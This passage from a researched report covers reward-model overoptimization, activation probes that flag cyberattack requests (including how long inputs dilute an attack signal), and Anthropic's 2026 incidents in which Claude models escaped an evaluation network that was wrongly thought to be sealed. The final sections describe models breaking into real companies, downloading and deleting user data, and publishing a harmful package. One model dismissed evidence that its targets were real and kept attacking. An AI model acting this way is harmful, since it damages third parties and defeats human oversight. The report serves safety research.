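At first, selection mostly replaces A with C, and the answers improve. Later it replaces C with D and E. By n = 100 the answers are worse than with no selection, although the score has risen at every step. Wahi also calculated a path that resembles reinforcement learning. Along this path, the true reward rises to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398 at the strongest setting.

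Random noise in the scores would not cause this decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Then quality rises, on average, by half as much as the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow among the highest-scoring answers. This can happen if, for example, longer answers were always better in the comparisons. The reward model may then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

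Tests for distribution shift that work well in a hospital are of little use here, because they would detect that the answers have changed, and training is meant to change them.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how quality rises and falls during optimization. Buying enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores are called the gold reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

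They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the new and the original model are to give the same answers. For each answer from the new model, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers. If the new model always gives an answer that the original gave half the time, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The curves use its square root, d, as the distance from the original model:

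Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The number α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

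Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-n, and at e times the peak distance (about 2.7) with reinforcement learning.

Developers can't calculate these peaks in advance, because α and β come from fitting the curve to gold scores. The proxy's scores don't help, since they keep rising past the gold peak. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so gold scores for several sizes can predict the peak for another. But outside such an experiment, those gold scores still have to come from people or some better judge. The estimate also has to be precise, because with reinforcement learning, increasing α/β from 2.5 to 3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 55.

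Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

The 2022 experiment used a model of the same general design as the proxies for its gold standard, so it could not show what happens when the people giving the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the scorer, which theirs were not. The same rise and fall has appeared in many later experiments, but the formulas deserve less trust for today's much stronger models.

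### Medical answers and robot drawers in 2026

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a more recent way of training. They scored answers with rubrics, or lists of criteria, and a language model judged whether an answer met each criterion. During training the judge was gpt-4o-mini, so its score was the proxy. Every 20 steps, claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, also graded the answers of the model being trained to test questions from a different source.

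In the medical run, which used an 8-billion-parameter model, the gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science over the last 200 steps, so developers who watched only that number would have thought the training was succeeding.

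Neither judge is ground truth. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the proxy rises. Errors that changed along with the answers could produce that pattern, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. A real decline in quality is therefore a much more likely explanation than a change in the gold judge's errors.

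The proposed remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method reduces overoptimization but doesn't stop it. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

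A gold score would have revealed the trouble in both of those runs, but *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a rising true success rate hides the harm. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that compares camera images with an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

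Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Its AUC, the measure used for the sepsis alert, was 0.85 for telling successes from failures. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539, little better than guessing. These were only 17% of all failures, and the rest were easy to recognize because the robot had usually made little progress:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Training made the rare wrong-drawer failures more common because they scored well. Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 for all attempts. Under gentle optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both met this condition, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both. The same happened on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer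 in 8.3% of 120 trials before training and 24.2% after.

Developers can apply this rule before training. They let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, compared with 5,040 in a training run, then label each outcome and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. The rule gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In a cube-stacking task, they tried three arrangements and predicted trouble in one. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

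The check works only for failures that somebody has thought to label, a weakness it shares with reliability estimates for separate driving situations. Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. Before scoring an attempt, they moved every object that the instruction doesn't mention back to its original place and re-rendered the images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the rate of such failures on the physical robot was 10.8%. But this fix requires a simulator in which objects can be moved back, and it addresses only one kind of mistake.

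### Limits on KL divergence

The most common protection is to limit how far training can move the language model. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward and maximize

average score − τ × KL divergence

A large τ keeps the answers close to those of the original model, where the reward model's test results are most likely to hold.

Wahi gives a simple bound that supports this idea. If the reward model's errors lie within a range of width M, the average overrating can grow by at most M√(KL/2). In the five-answer example, the errors run from −0.1 for C to +0.9 for E, so M is 1. At a KL divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.1. The best result, at n = 8, has a KL divergence of 1.1, where the bound is 0.75 but the overrating grows by only about 0.1. A KL limit strict enough to make the bound informative would have prevented most of the improvement.

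A distance limit also doesn't account for where the reward model's errors are. Wahi's second reward model wrongly gives the common, worthless answer A a score of 0.90, more than any other. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers then lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. A model that always answers A has a true reward of zero and a KL divergence of 0.69. The limit of 1.1 that is ideal for the first reward model would therefore not prevent this failure with the second.

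In the 2022 experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the original model, runs with a penalty had no better gold scores than runs without one, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A developer choosing τ therefore faces the same problem as one looking for the peak. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler training only delayed them.

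*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, in theory, whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how rare extreme errors are. If extreme errors are very rare (a light-tailed distribution) and errors are unrelated to true quality, quality can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. If extreme errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can reach an enormous average score while staying very close to the original model and getting no better.

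Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A new model that gives it once in a thousand times scores about 10 points higher on average. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006, because 99.9% of its answers are the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring text their automated search found was so unlikely under the original model that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the favorable theorem also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which they think is probably false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training with flawed reward models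 has worked as well as it has.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If one model scores an answer too highly and the others don't, averaging reduces the error, and the disagreement can serve as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for this approach using a gold model in place of human judges.

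Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles with real human preferences and came to a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random starting point and sample of text, and turned each into five reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The human comparisons used for training evidently did not determine how a reward model would judge the top answers.

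Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. When a single reward model selected the best of n summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the original model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members had different pretraining.

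But all the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of helpful answers in the human comparisons, but roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and lost many of their numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Every reward model scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data they may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Strong optimization pushes outputs far from that data, so disagreement between members is least reliable as a warning there.

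Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that disagreement alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose four reward models all give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all four overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a human verdict or an exact test.

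Partly shared errors also reduce the value of each additional member. If the errors of J reward models vary equally and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them works as well as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, four reward models were worth only about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.8.

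An uncertainty penalty makes the ensemble more cautious by subtracting a measure of disagreement, often the standard deviation, from the average score. If three reward models score one answer 6, 6 and 6 and another 9, 9 and 3, the second has the higher average, 7 against 6. The second answer's standard deviation is 2.8, so the penalty lowers its score to 4.2, while the first answer stays at 6 and wins. The penalty does not lower the score of an empty answer that all three models rate 9, because the models agree.

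In practice the penalty has made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did slightly better than the plain average for small reward models on one summarizing task, but that the average was the best or close to the best method overall. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The reward models chose a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems with the penalty and 10.0% with the plain average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The weak model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

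Reinforcement learning optimizes against an ensemble more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with school mathematics problems in which several models together supplied the reward. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. But late in training, the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, just as it had with a single evaluator.

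### Fresh labels and reward models that keep learning

If training moves the answers away from the original comparisons, developers can collect new comparisons on the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round add up. If k rounds cover a total distance d, the final gold reward is higher by

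βd log k

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The formula also has to fail at some point, because making the rounds shorter can't keep improving the result forever.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a gold model supplying new labels each round. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was the safest choice but left less room for improvement. Language models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization,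 so repairing the reward model with new labels may not repair a language model that has already learned from the faulty one.

Only fresh labels add new information about quality, and they are also the most expensive of these checks. They help only to the extent that labelers can judge the answers. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Labelers watching from the same viewpoint would have made the same mistake again.

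Some researchers avoid the expense of new human judgments by updating the reward model without them during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model the internal activations of the language model it is scoring, which change as training proceeds. They adjust a small part of the reward model after each step. The language model's win rate in comparisons was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary training on a standard dialogue test and 6.3 points higher on summaries, with little extra computation.

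These are sizable gains, but the new training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. For each question, the method treats the highest-scoring answer as the better one and the lowest-scoring as the worse. If the reward model overrates an answer enough to rank it first, the update teaches it to prefer that answer even more strongly. In the five-answer example, E would win every pair it appeared in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns more generally that evaluators and the models they train can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots.

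Developers can also keep the reward model fixed and use a better but more expensive judge sparingly to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues used such a judge to grade the medical run 30 times in 600 steps, and keeping the version from about step 240 would have avoided the decline. Picking the version with the judge's highest gold score makes that score an optimization target too. Choosing among 30 versions is far weaker optimization than the training itself, but the effect accumulates if a team reuses the same questions and judge for every new model. Wahi therefore recommends reserving a final set of test questions that isn't used for any of these choices.

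## Language-model probes on inputs unlike their training data

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Developers train probes to recognize, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack, so that they can stop the model from answering. A probe can end up outside the conditions under which its guarantee holds even if nobody optimizes against it, because users send texts unlike its training examples and developers change the model it reads.

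### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The simplest probe uses one layer and works as follows:

1. Multiply each number in a token's list by a fixed weight and add up the results. The sum is the token's score.
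2. Average the scores of all the tokens in the text.
3. Raise an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

Developers train a probe's weights on texts with labels such as "attack" or "harmless". They then use other labeled texts to choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.

Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. Running every request through a second language model of similar ability can double the cost of a service, but a probe uses activations the first model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

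The guarantee is a pair of error rates measured on labeled test texts. It assumes that new texts resemble the test texts, that the model still produces the same activations for the same text, and that the threshold still separates attacks from harmless requests. If one of these assumptions fails, the guarantee lapses without warning.

### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because harmless requests can look very similar to harmful ones. Someone who asks how hackers broke into a company in 2017 may be a student, and someone who wants to find the weak points in a program may be its author.

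The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 conversations that turn into an attack over several messages. It contained no long texts, although Gemini accepts about a million tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because the request inside matched one in the training data.

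The threshold was set by weighting a false alarm on a harmless request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that catches 91% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless requests raises about 77 false alarms for each attack it catches. The procedure for setting the threshold used only short texts, so it did not test whether the threshold suited long ones.

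### How averaging hides a short attack

The simplest probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose each token in an attack request scores 3, each ordinary token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A request with 50 attack tokens and 10 ordinary ones has an average of

(50 × 3 − 10 × 1) / 60 = 2.33

and raises an alarm. If the same 50 tokens stand among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is

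(50 × 3 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,050 = −0.9998

The probe misses the attack once a text has more than 150 ordinary tokens. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a long text without an attack scores −1, and including the attack changes the score by only 0.0002, far less than the normal variation between texts.

An attention probe takes a weighted average of token scores and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Ordinary tokens can still outweigh the attack tokens, but only in a longer input. Suppose an input has 50 attack tokens that score 3 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and each attack token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. The average is 2.33 with 10,000 ordinary tokens, but −0.79 with 900,000. The attention probe in the study missed 87.9% of long attacks.

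Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the text, and adds these values up. Adding ordinary text doesn't lower a maximum, and the probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless token with a high score. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, a text of 500 tokens has a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 9%. The MultiMax probe flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests and 7.8% of ordinary long ones.

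The researchers selected a compromise probe for further experiments. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, a stretch inside the attack still averages 3. A single stray token that scores 5 among nine ordinary ones would trigger a probe that uses the highest token score, but with equal weights its stretch averages only −0.4.

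The table gives error rates in percent. "Security questions" are harmless requests about cybersecurity that resemble attacks.

| Test | Simple average | Attention | MultiMax | Ten-token stretches | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attack conversations missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
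| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short security questions flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security conversations flagged | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The new design largely solves the problem of length, but it still misses about a quarter of the attack conversations. In these, the intent becomes clear only over several messages, so there may be no ten tokens that reveal it. The training set also had only 41 such conversations. An older design, which keeps the highest value of a running average, missed just 5.4% of them but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. The figures for harmless conversations are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. If so, the gap between 8.2% and 11.5% is two conversations.

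Developers can also add long texts to the training data. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long requests, slightly better on both counts than the ten-token design. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for long texts don't fit into the processors' memory. A better design achieved almost the same result when trained only on short texts.

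Ordinary tests would not have shown that design's advantage. On 12 public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, the attention probe was among the best designs. A developer who relied on those results could easily have chosen it, even though it misses seven out of eight long attacks.

### Probes compared with language models

Language models used as classifiers also have trouble with some of these inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 55% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues combined all their tests into one weighted error, which was 2.0% for Flash, 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.6% for the ten-token probe, 3.7% for Flash-Lite and 6.2% for the simple average. Flash and Pro both had lower errors than any probe, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The uncertainties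 are wide, so it is fair to conclude that the best probe is about as good as Flash and Pro and far cheaper to run.

Probes and language-model classifiers work well together in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. With Flash as the second stage, one cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges again overlap. The cascade relies on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong. A probe that simply averages over the input would not meet this condition on long inputs, because an attack buried in code scores almost exactly like harmless code, so the language model would never see it.

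The study informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. It covered only inputs, so its error rates don't apply to probes used on Gemini's answers.

### Moving a probe to another dataset

Texts can differ from the training data in many ways besides length, and two later studies of such differences suggest opposite conclusions.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether a language model would get a mathematics problem right. The training data were competition problems from MATH. On new MATH problems, standard probes reached an AUC of 0.779, where 0.5 is guessing. On school word problems from GSM8K, the same probes on the same models reached only 0.630.

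A second type of probe held up better. Its input is a list of 300 angles, each between the new activations and those of one reference example, called an anchor. The anchored probes reached 0.818 on MATH and 0.753 on GSM8K, although all the anchors came from MATH. The anchors may not explain the whole difference, because the standard probes used one layer and the anchored probes used all of them.

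Anchors did not help probes recognize unsafe answers. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on another, then swapped the two. Standard probes averaged 0.783 and anchored ones 0.779, compared with 0.93 and 0.91 when trained and tested on the same collection. The real conversations in one collection were further from the anchors than the curated prompts in the other, which suggests that anchors work only where they resemble the new data.

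In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) found a probe that kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on inputs unlike its training data. Their prompts list eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by filler and a question about one of the nouns. The probe reads from the activations which action belongs to that noun. If its reading differs from the model's answer, the answer is probably wrong. On ordinary test prompts, a score based on this disagreement detected errors better than the model's confidence, with an AUC 0.079 higher. The probe's confidence alone added only 0.003, which could be chance.

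The researchers then tested the unchanged probe on prompts with new nouns and actions, new filler text, or a different amount of interference between the list and the question. With each change alone, the probe beat the model's confidence on all six models tested, by an average of 0.100. With two changes at once, it beat confidence on five of the six.

This result is encouraging, but it shows only a relative advantage. The probe and the model's confidence could both become less accurate while the gap between them stays the same. The task is also artificial. On the ordinary prompts, a simple measure of how spread out the model's answer probabilities are did nearly as well as the disagreement score, without needing a probe.

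The two studies also differed in how much they changed the inputs. Ravulapalli and colleagues swapped words and filler, but the model still had to look up a pair in a list. The other study used competition problems and school problems, and the early signs of a correct solution may differ between them. "Shift" can refer to either kind of change, so a developer has to test the probe on labeled examples of the new texts.

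### Moving a probe to another model

Different models arrange their activations differently, so a standard probe trained on one is normally useless on another. Bakker and Louizos found that standard probes transferred between two models of the same width and depth did no better than guessing. Anchored probes can be transferred because both models can process the same reference examples, so the list of angles has the same length and order in each. On MATH, anchored probes from other models averaged 0.780, as good as standard probes trained on the target model.

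The transfer can also fail completely. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe reached 0.524. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so its activations did contain the information. Probes for trivia questions transferred to GPT-OSS very well. Telling which probes work on the new model requires labels from that model.

### Thresholds that do not move with the scores

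AUC measures only how well a probe ranks attacks above harmless requests. Suppose harmless requests score around −2 and attacks around 2, with the threshold at 0. If every score rises by 2, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but about half of the harmless requests raise an alarm.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to recognize the moments before a failure in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained it with a black rectangle blocking part of the camera image. Its AUC was 0.972 with the rectangle and 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. The first figure is probably too high, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. AUC also measures only how well the probe ranks cases, so a high value doesn't guarantee a useful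 threshold for predicting failure.

They then set the threshold so that only 5% of the moments in undisturbed runs scored above it. The probe still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run, because each run has many moments. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs.

### Rechecking a probe after an update

Companies often update their models, and unless a probe is retrained, it then reads activations from a model it wasn't trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of probe on two open models before and after 12 kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 cases. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

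The results depended mostly on the type of update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to reduce the computing resources it needs, caused large drops in 16 of 840 cases, or about 2%. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused large drops in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. It also left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of cases. The rate was only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

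After an update, the model usually still contains the information but represents it differently. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same unlabeled texts through the old and new models, calculates a transformation that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. The method works only if the developer still has the old model or has saved its activations.

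Bakker and Louizos also found that anchored probes lost less than standard ones when they fine-tuned two models. That makes them a sensible choice for a model that changes often, but they can still lose accuracy and need the same checks. After an update, developers need to measure several things again:

- The AUC of every probe on labeled texts. Duan recommends this after any fine-tuning, with quick spot checks after quantization.
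- The share of current, ordinary requests that the old threshold flags, because the AUC doesn't reveal a change in the level of the scores.
- The error rates for long texts and for conversations, separately from short requests. Duan's probes read only the last token of each prompt, so the study gives no evidence about designs that combine scores across a long text.
- All of these once more after a repair.

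If there are too many probes to test at once, developers can start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a program to predict drops in probe performance from information available before the model update, and it found large drops much faster than checking in random order. These predictions can't replace testing, because a probe stops working without any outward sign.

Monitors that read activations may become more important, because reading what a model writes may be becoming a less effective way to monitor it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes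 many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers still understand poorly.

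## Claude's cybersecurity tests: isolation assumed and not checked

To find out how much damage a model could do, a developer has to switch off the classifiers that block cyberattacks. Anthropic tests its Claude models this way in capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The test environment had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its test provider knew about.

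### One assumption behind three protections

The argument for testing without safeguards was that the environment was sealed, so an attack could reach only fictional targets. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that such tests are safe only if the environment is sealed. In Li and colleagues' formula, the assumption A was that no machine in the exercise could reach the internet.

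The prompt and the monitoring also relied on A, the assumption that the test network was isolated. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag, which would have been harmless on a sealed network. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. When A turned out to be false, all three protections failed together, as Ariane 5's two inertial units had. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

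The prompt also made the lapse worse. If a model reads that it has no internet access and then finds a working website, either the prompt is wrong or the website is simulated. Cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a simulation was plausible at first.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, but doesn't explain who assumed what. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests. Unlike many assumptions behind safety guarantees, isolation was easy to check. A short program on each machine could have tried to open a public web page before the exercise began.

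### How the incidents came to light

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. In that case, the isolation existed but failed. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past tests and stopped all cybersecurity testing. It found three incidents on July 24, notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. It had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of these runs dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

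Other developers had the same problem. A spokesperson for Irregular calls the cases at Anthropic and two other developers "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" in Martin (2026), *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, but declines to say whether it affected further clients. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular says it told all four developers about the issue in late July, according to Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. The developers then informed the public separately.

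The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar incident much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the models in its own tests internet access. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The behavior had begun three days earlier. General network monitoring detected it because a model had used an anonymity service that stands out in network traffic. A similar alarm would have been even easier to set for Irregular's exercises, because any outgoing traffic is suspicious on a network that should have no internet connection.

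### Effects on real organizations

The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the systems of a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted a user account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
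| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one security company's database | The session timed out while it prepared another package |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |

The damage could have been much greater. The public software registry removed the Mythos 5 package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them.

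Another assumption was that the model could complete its task. The research model's target machine shut down after 24 hours, as scheduled, but the run continued without it. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried to give up seven more times.

Giving the model a way to end the task would have been a simple fallback. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replays started at the point where the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started later, after it had begun to question whether the internet was real.

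### Evidence that the surroundings were real

Anthropic's analysis of September 9 relied heavily on such replays. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point, often after editing what it had just read, and counted how often it took the same action.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. Anthropic showed the outputs from the run, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question.

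Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. In replays, Anthropic added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as often as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

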